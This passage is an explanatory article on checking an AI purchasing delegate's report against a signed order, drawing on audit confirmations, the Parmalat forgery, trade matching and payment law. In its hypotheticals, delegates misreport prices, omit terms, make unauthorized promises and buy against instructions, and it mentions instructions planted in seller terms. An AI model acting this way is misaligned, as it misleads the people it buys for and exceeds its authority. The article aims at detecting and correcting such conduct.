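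Yeary describes an earlier experiment in which Davis, Neter and Palmer worked with a large Minnesota bank. The bank's internal auditors mailed duplicate statements to checking-account customers and asked them to compare each duplicate with the original. Because both documents came from the bank, a careful customer could find a difference between them and still miss a mistake that appeared in both, unless the customer also kept a checkbook. Comparing two copies of the same chair order can likewise miss a mistake that appears in both.

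### The bank account that Parmalat invented

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company with about 36,000 employees, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America disowned an account that supposedly held most of the company's cash. In its complaint, the SEC (2003) alleged that a Cayman Islands subsidiary called Bonlat had claimed €3.95 billion in cash and securities at the bank, and that Bonlat's auditors had certified its 2002 accounts on the strength of a forged confirmation. (The SEC later revised its figures. Its amended complaint put the overstatement of cash and securities at the end of 2002 at no less than €2.4 billion, and used €3.95 billion for the overstatement of assets a year later.)

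The forgery took little skill. Bonlat's books were full of invented sales, so it needed a bank account that appeared to hold the proceeds. According to Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*, Parmalat's former finance chief testified that the company picked Bank of America at random and made the paperwork with a scanner, a computer and a printer.

Bonlat's auditor was the Italian affiliate of Grant Thornton. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports that the auditor obtained the false document, dated 6 March 2003, during its audit. When the auditor later wrote to Bank of America, the bank replied that it had no account relationship with Bonlat. Storelli says the auditor sent this query under pressure from Italy's market regulator. The bank answered on a Wednesday, according to the Taipei Times (2003), and Parmalat disclosed the answer that Friday, 19 December.

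The process failed to establish whether the March document had come from the bank. The bank had the correct information and readily provided it once the question reached someone there. A digital signature would have let the auditor detect a forgery made with a scanner, but only if the auditor had got the bank's public key from the bank itself. The forger could otherwise have supplied a false key, just as a delegate that invents a seller can supply that seller's key.

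Others then relied on that check without repeating it. Italian law made companies change their main auditor every nine years, so Deloitte took over the group's audit in 1999. But Parmalat kept Grant Thornton for most of its offshore companies, and so had in effect chosen who would examine the part that was false. Parmalat's new management later sued Deloitte, claiming that it "simply took Grant Thornton's 'word' that the money was there", according to The Independent. Deloitte called the suit unjustified, and its refusal to certify the accounts in October 2003 had begun the unravelling.

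Perhaps no procedure would have helped. Parmalat executives testified that Grant Thornton's partners in Italy knew about the fraud and helped to set it up. The courts were still weighing this testimony when Storelli wrote in 2005. If the testimony was true, the failure was in trusting the auditors who requested the confirmation, and better evidence from the bank would have gone to people who already knew about the fraud.

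### Matching trades in securities markets

Audit confirmations usually arrive months after the deal and cover only a sample. Securities firms confirm their trades the same day, in two ways.

Suppose a pension fund's manager buys 10,000 shares at $42.15 through a broker, and the broker's system records $42.51. In one design, the broker sends the manager a confirmation at $42.51, and the manager or the fund's custodian bank *affirms* (agrees to) it. If neither checks the price first, the fund overpays by $3,600. In the other design, *matching*, the manager and the broker each send their own version of the trade to a shared system, which compares the security, quantity, price, settlement date and other fields. Here the prices differ, so the trade stops until somebody finds out which is right.

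On 28 May 2024, the US cut the time between a trade and its settlement (the exchange of shares for money) from two business days to one, so firms now aim to affirm trades by 9 p.m. New York time on the day they make them. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which runs the settlement system, reported that investment firms met that deadline for about 73% of trades in January 2024 and about 95% soon after the change.

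That is a far better response rate than the Chicago bank got from its borrowers, mostly because the incentives differ. A borrower lost nothing by throwing away the auditor's letter, but a late affirmation can cost a firm money the next day, and US rules require brokers to have agreements or procedures for completing affirmation on the day of the trade. A firm that pays only against signed orders gives its sellers a similar incentive.

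The 95% figure measures how many trades were affirmed on time, but it is weak evidence that their details were accurate. A match in DTCC's system can trigger affirmation automatically, so the figure combines trades that software compared field by field with trades that someone may have approved without checking.

Matching is particularly good at exposing deals that only one party has recorded. One of Bonlat's fictitious entries was a $620 million sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer. A matching system would have required the importer to submit its own record of the purchase, which it didn't have.

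But Bonlat had supposedly bought the milk from Camfield, a shell company in Singapore. Storelli reports that Camfield's nominal chief executive was Parmalat's switchboard operator, who didn't know he held the job. Parmalat could have submitted Camfield's half of the trade itself, and every field would have matched. Catching this would require checking who controls each participant, separately from comparing their data.

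### Assent and knowledge

These designs differ mainly in how much the counterparty has to know before a wrong figure can pass:

| Design | What the counterparty does | How a wrong figure gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Negative request | Replies only if it disagrees | It never replies |
| Filled-in request, or affirming a broker's confirmation | Agrees to a figure the other side wrote | It replies without checking |
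| Blank request | Supplies the figure | It guesses, or gets the figure from whoever made the mistake |
| Matching | Supplies every field independently | Both sides make the same mistake, or one side controls both versions |

Countersigning the chair order is closest to affirmation, because the delegate signs terms that the seller's agent drafted, and matching hashes don't show that the two understood the deal the same way.

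A design closer to matching would have each agent fill in a blank term sheet from the negotiation before seeing the other's version. If the seller's agent entered 24 months of free replacement and the delegate entered `"not_discussed"`, the mismatch would reveal the promise before anyone signed. If both agents left it out, matching would miss it too. Signatures would still be necessary afterwards, since a match doesn't commit anyone to the terms.

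### What changes when software replies

Of the problems in this record, inattention should carry over least to software. An ordinary program can compare an order with a stored copy every time. It can also fill in a blank request as easily as it can approve a filled-in one, so the extra work that put off the borrowers in Chicago would nearly disappear. There would be little reason to use negative requests, which save effort by treating silence as agreement. When software is silent, the server may be down or somebody may have blocked the message.

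This assumes that the program looks up its own record. A language model that receives "Please confirm that the total was $7,200 including delivery" might agree because the sentence sounds right. The experiments with wrong balances tested people, so they don't show how often a model would do this. Advani's judges took an agent's confident language as proof of success, so we shouldn't assume the rate is low. A blank request doesn't contain the answer, and the seller could have its order database reply instead of its negotiating agent.

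Independence may be harder to get from software than from people. Two clerks at different companies will often make different mistakes, but two agents built on the same model could misread an ambiguous delivery date in the same way, and their term sheets would match despite the error. An agent could also fill in a blank form by copying the other side's last message, much as a person might phone the company to ask what to write.

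Faster software doesn't solve the problems of Parmalat's forged letter, the shell company in Singapore or a seller that profits from an error. Some counterparties, such as the federal government, also refuse to answer confirmation requests as a matter of policy, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A seller's software could have the same policy.

A bank can truthfully confirm a company's cash balance without mentioning that the company has also guaranteed another party's loan. The PCAOB therefore suggests that auditors who ask a bank about cash also consider asking about credit lines, other debts and guarantees. The scope of the question matters just as much with software. If the manager asked only for confirmation of the $7,460 for the chairs, the answer would be an accurate "yes" that left out the desks. To learn about the desks, the manager would have to ask what else the delegate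 had promised.

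## Checking the delegate's report and using records in a dispute

The firm has a message from its delegate ("40 chairs, $7,200 including delivery, two-year replacement") and a signed order to check it against. The check has four steps:

1. Get the order by a route the delegate doesn't control, such as directly from the seller. If the only copy came through the delegate, ask the seller for its own copy without mentioning any of the terms.
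2. Verify the signatures with a public key that the firm has already linked to this seller, and confirm that the order number is new. If anything fails, hold the payment and go no further.
3. Compare the order with the instructions in force when the delegate signed it.
4. Compare the order with the delegate's message.

Checking the deal against the delegate's instructions comes before checking the delegate's message, because a delegate can accurately report a deal it had no permission to make. An unauthorized deal may need to be stopped within hours, while correcting a wrong summary of an authorized one can usually wait.

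Step 3 needs a dated copy of the instructions, stored outside the delegate. Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, proposes that the operator save both the person's original words and the limits that software derived from them (The Conversation, republished by Stuff as *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it*, 2026). If the manager asked for "40 chairs with armrests, under $7,500" and the limits left out the armrests, an investigator could see where the mistake began.

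Some mistakes would pass this comparison. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit its user set. The passenger has one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. No field is wrong, so only someone who knows about airports would object.

### Five results for the chairs

In this version of the deal, neither promise from the chat made it into the order.

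| Item | Delegate's message | Signed order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 40 chairs | 40 chairs | Agreement |
| Price | $7,200 including delivery | $7,200 plus $260 delivery | Contradiction |
| Returns | Nothing | 14 days from delivery | Omission from the message |
| Replacement | Two years | Nothing | Claim absent from the order |
| Desks | Nothing | Nothing | Promise found only in the transcript |

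**Quantity.** The manager has nothing to do until the chairs arrive and somebody counts them.

**Price.** The firm should expect to pay $7,460, because its own side signed for that amount. It should check the chat to see what went wrong. If the agents agreed on $7,460 in the chat, the delegate only misreported the price. If the seller's agent offered $7,200 with delivery and then added $260 to the order, the delegate signed the wrong terms, and the firm should ask the seller for a correction. The seller can refuse, because the signed total would probably prevail in court.

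Nobody disagrees about the 14-day return period, but the manager needs to know about it. The software should add it to the notice and put the deadline in a calendar. If the chairs arrive on 15 March and the 14 days are calendar days, the deadline is 29 March.

The firm should ask the seller to sign an amendment that adds the two years. It should ask before paying or, failing that, while it can still return the chairs, because the seller then has a reason to agree. Until the seller signs, the firm should budget as if it had no such promise.

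The promise about desks should go to whoever is responsible for buying them. That person can accept it and write down what it means, for example that the seller may submit the first quote. If they don't accept it, the firm should quickly tell the seller in writing that the delegate had no authority to make it. If the firm knows about the unauthorized promise but says nothing and keeps the benefits of the deal, it may be treated as having approved the promise (ratification).

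### Who should write the notice

Ordinary software should make these comparisons and write the notice to the manager. Given the same order, it produces the same notice every time, and instructions planted in the seller's terms can't make it leave out the delivery charge. AP2 similarly requires every role to run its verification in deterministic code, even if a language model handles that role's messages.

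The notice for the chairs could look like this:

```
ORDER 7F3A, Example Seller Inc. Signatures verified.

40 chairs, model CH-204, at $180.00     $7,200.00
Delivery                                  $260.00
Total                                   $7,460.00
Arrives by 15 March 2027
Returns: 14 days from delivery

DIFFERENCES FROM YOUR AGENT'S REPORT
Total: your agent reported $7,200.00 including delivery
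Replacement: your agent reported two years. Not in the order.

POSSIBLE PROMISE IN THE CHAT, NOT IN THE ORDER
"Seller will be first choice for desks next quarter."
```

Software can't reliably compare an order with a paragraph of prose, so the delegate should submit its report in the same fields as the term sheet. If a language model extracts the fields from prose instead, its output should only raise flags. If the program finds a field it doesn't recognize, it should print it unchanged, because skipping it would create the same kind of omission the check is meant to catch.

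Once the manager gets this notice, the delegate's own account of the terms is nearly redundant. The delegate's message is still useful for things the order can't contain, such as why it chose this seller. The firm should also keep comparing the delegate's account with the notice to learn how reliable the delegate is.

The firm, or a company the operator doesn't control, should run the program. If the operator runs it, the check still catches a careless delegate, but a dishonest operator could change the notice as easily as the delegate's message.

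### When a person should look

A simple rule is to ask for human review when the expected loss from an error is greater than the cost of looking for it:

$$p \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the chance of an error that the software missed, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *C* is the cost of the check. If the reviewer would catch only half of these errors, the left side should be halved.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. In this example, a check takes ten minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, so *C* is $10.

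| Purchase | Chance of a missed error | Loss | Expected loss | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $12 phone case | 5% | $12 | $0.60 | No |
| 40 chairs from the usual supplier | 1% | $500 | $5.00 | No |
| 40 chairs from an unknown seller | 2% | $7,460 | $149.20 | Yes |
| The promise about desks | 30% | $1,500 | $450.00 | Yes |

The firm stands to lose much more with an unknown seller because it might never receive the chairs or get its money back. With the usual supplier, it would probably just have to sort out a wrong delivery.

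*p* is the hardest number to find. Published misreporting rates are a poor guide because they vary widely between models and because software would catch many of the misreports. A firm is better off measuring its own rate by checking some orders at random. If 5% of its small orders contained an error, a random sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Checking all 50 at $10 each would cost $500.

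Random checks also help catch small, repeated losses that the rule misses. Under the rule, an unjustified $4 fee on a single order is never worth a $10 check, even if the fee is certain, but the same fee on 5,000 orders costs the firm $20,000.

### Before signing or afterwards

Software can compare the draft order with the manager's instructions before the delegate signs, and it should do so every time because the check takes almost no time or computing power. A person's approval takes longer, and the offer may expire in the meantime. Goodwin recommends a pause for unusual sellers, atypical amounts and new payment methods. It says that having users review every seller's terms would reduce risk further but make the product less attractive.

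Checking afterwards is enough when the firm can undo a mistake cheaply. In deciding whether to require approval first, *L* should therefore include only the loss that the firm couldn't reverse later. If returning the chairs would cost $400 and the chance of a mistake is 2%, approval before signing is worth at most $8, which is less than the manager's time is worth. With a nonrefundable flight or a custom-made desk, the firm could lose the whole price once the delegate signs.

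A consumer probably buys few enough things through a delegate to approve each purchase, except very cheap ones. But consumers lack software to check the delegate's report against the records. A bank or wallet could do this for them and send a short notice with the total and the return deadline, but under AP2 the bank normally doesn't receive the order.

A purchasing department has the opposite problem, with too many orders to approve and plenty of software. Many departments already use a "three-way match", which compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice before anyone pays. The seller-signed order can serve as the purchase order in that match, so the department needs to add only the comparison with the delegate's report. The lawyers Wagner and Mushahwar warn that controls built around a person clicking "approve" may need redesigning for software that starts payments.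 They also suggest that companies find out:

- who can suspend a compromised agent's credentials, and how fast
- whether the company's retention rules and litigation holds cover agent logs
- whether the contract with the agent platform gives the company access to those logs

The last item is the most urgent for the chair buyer, since the operator has the only transcript on the firm's side.

### Electronic records and automated contracts

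If the firm and the seller end up in court, neither can get out of the chair order just because it is a JSON file signed by two programs. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), a US federal law from 2000, bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because it is electronic. It gives the same protection to contracts formed by "electronic agents", as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the party they are supposed to bind. Agency law determines whether they are, so E-SIGN doesn't settle whether the firm has to honour the promise about desks.

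The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every state has enacted, is more explicit. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms, so the manager's failure to read the order is no defence. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with the other side's software if that software gave no chance to correct it. This doesn't obviously help someone whose own delegate made the mistake.

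New York, whose law the chair order chooses, is the exception because it has its own electronic signatures statute instead of UETA. The parties would therefore rely on E-SIGN for the point about electronic agents.

Legal validity is separate from proof that a file is genuine. Rule 902 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person certify a copy of electronic data, typically by showing that its hash matches the original's. The firm could then submit the order without calling a technician as a witness, although the seller could still argue that somebody had stolen its signing key.

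If the seller is in Italy, the EU's eIDAS regulation applies to its electronic signatures. A court can't reject one merely because it is electronic, but eIDAS gives more weight to "qualified" tools from supervised providers. A qualified signature has the same effect as a handwritten one. Under eIDAS only a natural person can sign, so a company uses an electronic *seal* instead. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from that company. The seller's agent would presumably use a seal, and if that seal isn't qualified, the court decides how much weight to give it.

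A qualified time stamp is presumed to show the correct date and time. If the firm's 16:58 countersignature in the failed exchange had carried one, the seller would have had to prove that the time was wrong.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it directly addresses unexpected actions by a delegate. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, each action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on an action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

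The firm could use that rule to contest the promise about desks, arguing that nobody expects a delegate sent to buy 40 chairs to promise next quarter's furniture order. A mandate that covered only chairs would help with both this argument and the defense against a claim of apparent authority.

### When a payment counts as unauthorized

A buyer who has already paid may want the bank to reverse the payment. In the United States, a reversal depends largely on whether the payment was authorized, and the rules vary by payment method.

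**Consumer debit payments and bank transfers** fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent to buy a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Because the consumer let the agent use the account, the payment probably counts as authorized, which would leave the consumer with the loss. Goodwin reaches the same conclusion and calls the matter largely settled, while FBT Gibbons calls it a gap that no regulator has addressed. The consumer's main protection is to tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission, but this covers only later payments.

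**Consumer credit cards** give buyers more protection. A payment still counts as authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin says this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a consumer can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The seller usually bears the loss, and Goodwin expects some buyers to use this right just because they dislike what the agent chose. A signed order would help the seller show that it delivered what was ordered.

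Business payments have less protection because Regulation E and the credit card rules on disputed goods were written for consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers commercial payment orders and lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. If someone hijacked the delegate and it paid a false seller $7,460 by bank transfer, the firm would probably bear the loss.

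**Digital currency payments through x402** have no chargebacks, as FBT Gibbons points out. Some issuers of dollar-linked currencies can freeze funds, but usually only at the request of a court or the police. For a buyer, the choice to pay this way can matter more than any record of the deal.

None of these rules covers the firm's complaint about the chairs. The seller charged the price in the order, so the complaint about the $260 is against the operator, whose delegate misreported the price. Goodwin considers disputes between users and agent platforms the main legal risk, because the statutes don't resolve them. Their outcomes will depend on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist.

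The firm would also have to show that the false message caused it a loss. Suppose another seller had offered the same chairs for $7,300 delivered. If the manager would have returned the first set and bought from that seller, but didn't learn the real price until day 16, the message arguably cost the firm $160, less the cost of the return. To prove this, the firm needs the rival quote and the delegate's message, both dated and stored on its own systems. A purchasing department might easily throw the message away once it had the correct order.

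### What the card companies offer

American Express comes closest to a guarantee. In American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, it says that it will in future protect cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The announced terms cover US credit cards that it issues, and they set several conditions:

- The agent must be registered with American Express, which was still developing the specifications for registration when it published the terms.
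- The agent must have sent American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder approved.
- The cardholder must first try to return the goods, where that is possible.

If the purchase doesn't match the approved intent, the protection covers the full charge and other reasonable costs directly caused by the error. American Express may reject a claim if the intent was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Buyers who want this protection should therefore write instructions that someone can check, such as "armrests, under $190 each" instead of "good chairs". American Express can also change the terms at any time.

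The chair purchase would probably not qualify, because the manager approved up to $7,500 and the delegate spent $7,460. The purchase matched the manager's intent, and only the report was wrong.

Visa's rules put more responsibility on the cardholder, who must answer for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to TinyFish's newsletter *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. The rules also require the agent's provider to obtain defined instructions and apply controls. FBT Gibbons dates Visa's first explicit provisions on agents to April 2026 and says Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents.

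TinyFish's *The dispute file is the spec* reports that Visa also requires order confirmations to include the goods, total price, currency and seller's contact details, and to be kept for at least 120 days. That would be long enough for a dispute over the delivery charge but far too short for one over a two-year replacement promise, so the firm needs its own copy.

According to TinyFish, neither network's public dispute guide has a separate category for agent purchases, so a consumer whose agent bought the wrong shoes would have to use one designed for other problems. TinyFish's *Four stories about the same purchase* also notes that, under Visa's rules, the agent's provider plays no part in authorizing or settling the payment. The provider therefore has no formal role in the dispute, even though it knows the most about what the agent did.

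Visa's *Build a future where we trust AI agents to shop and buy* promises only to help provide access to protections such as dispute resolution. Visa acknowledges in a separate paper on payment priorities that purchases without a person present need new liability frameworks. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* offers an audit trail that all parties can use to resolve a dispute "quickly and fairly". A good trail could speed up a decision, but it doesn't determine who pays.

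Payment companies largely agree that this is unsettled. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses among seller, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud. The Paypers reported a similar warning from Chargebacks911, which sells software for managing such disputes and so has an interest in making the problem sound urgent.

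### Evidence without a remedy

In a related criticism, Luitel argued in August 2026 that AP2's records can show what limits a user approved and what each company saw, but that the protocol doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone retrieves them. Fortune republished his article as *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) and went further in the headline, calling the protocol "no help" to someone whose agent buys something they didn't approve.

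In his example, a person asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the right account, the operator has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

AP2 would help if every company in that purchase used it, because the seller would have to refuse an agent that had no signed mandate to buy. The headline is therefore too harsh. But an agent that can log in to a shop account that has a saved card can buy without AP2, and the retailer would never receive the instruction not to buy.

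AP2 does not specify who bears a loss. One can defend this omission because providing evidence and assigning liability are separate tasks. The same signed mandate may support a debit payment in one country and a credit card payment in another, and different laws would assign the loss. A remedy also depends on evidence. American Express can promise to cover purchases that depart from a cardholder's intent only because it plans to collect a record of that intent.

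This is a good answer on liability but a poor one on storage. Providing evidence includes settling how long to keep a record and how to retrieve it, since a signed checkout is of little use to a buyer who can't get it back.

Evidence without a liability rule can also favour sellers. A mandate for up to $7,500 helps the seller prove that the firm authorized a $7,460 purchase, whatever the delegate told the manager afterwards. Buyers would gain more from the same records if operators had to pay when their agents exceeded instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued for this at a banking conference in November, but that is one official's opinion and not a rule.

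Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require companies to link their records to one another, so the three accurate accounts of the shirt purchase could remain unconnected even if the bill passed.
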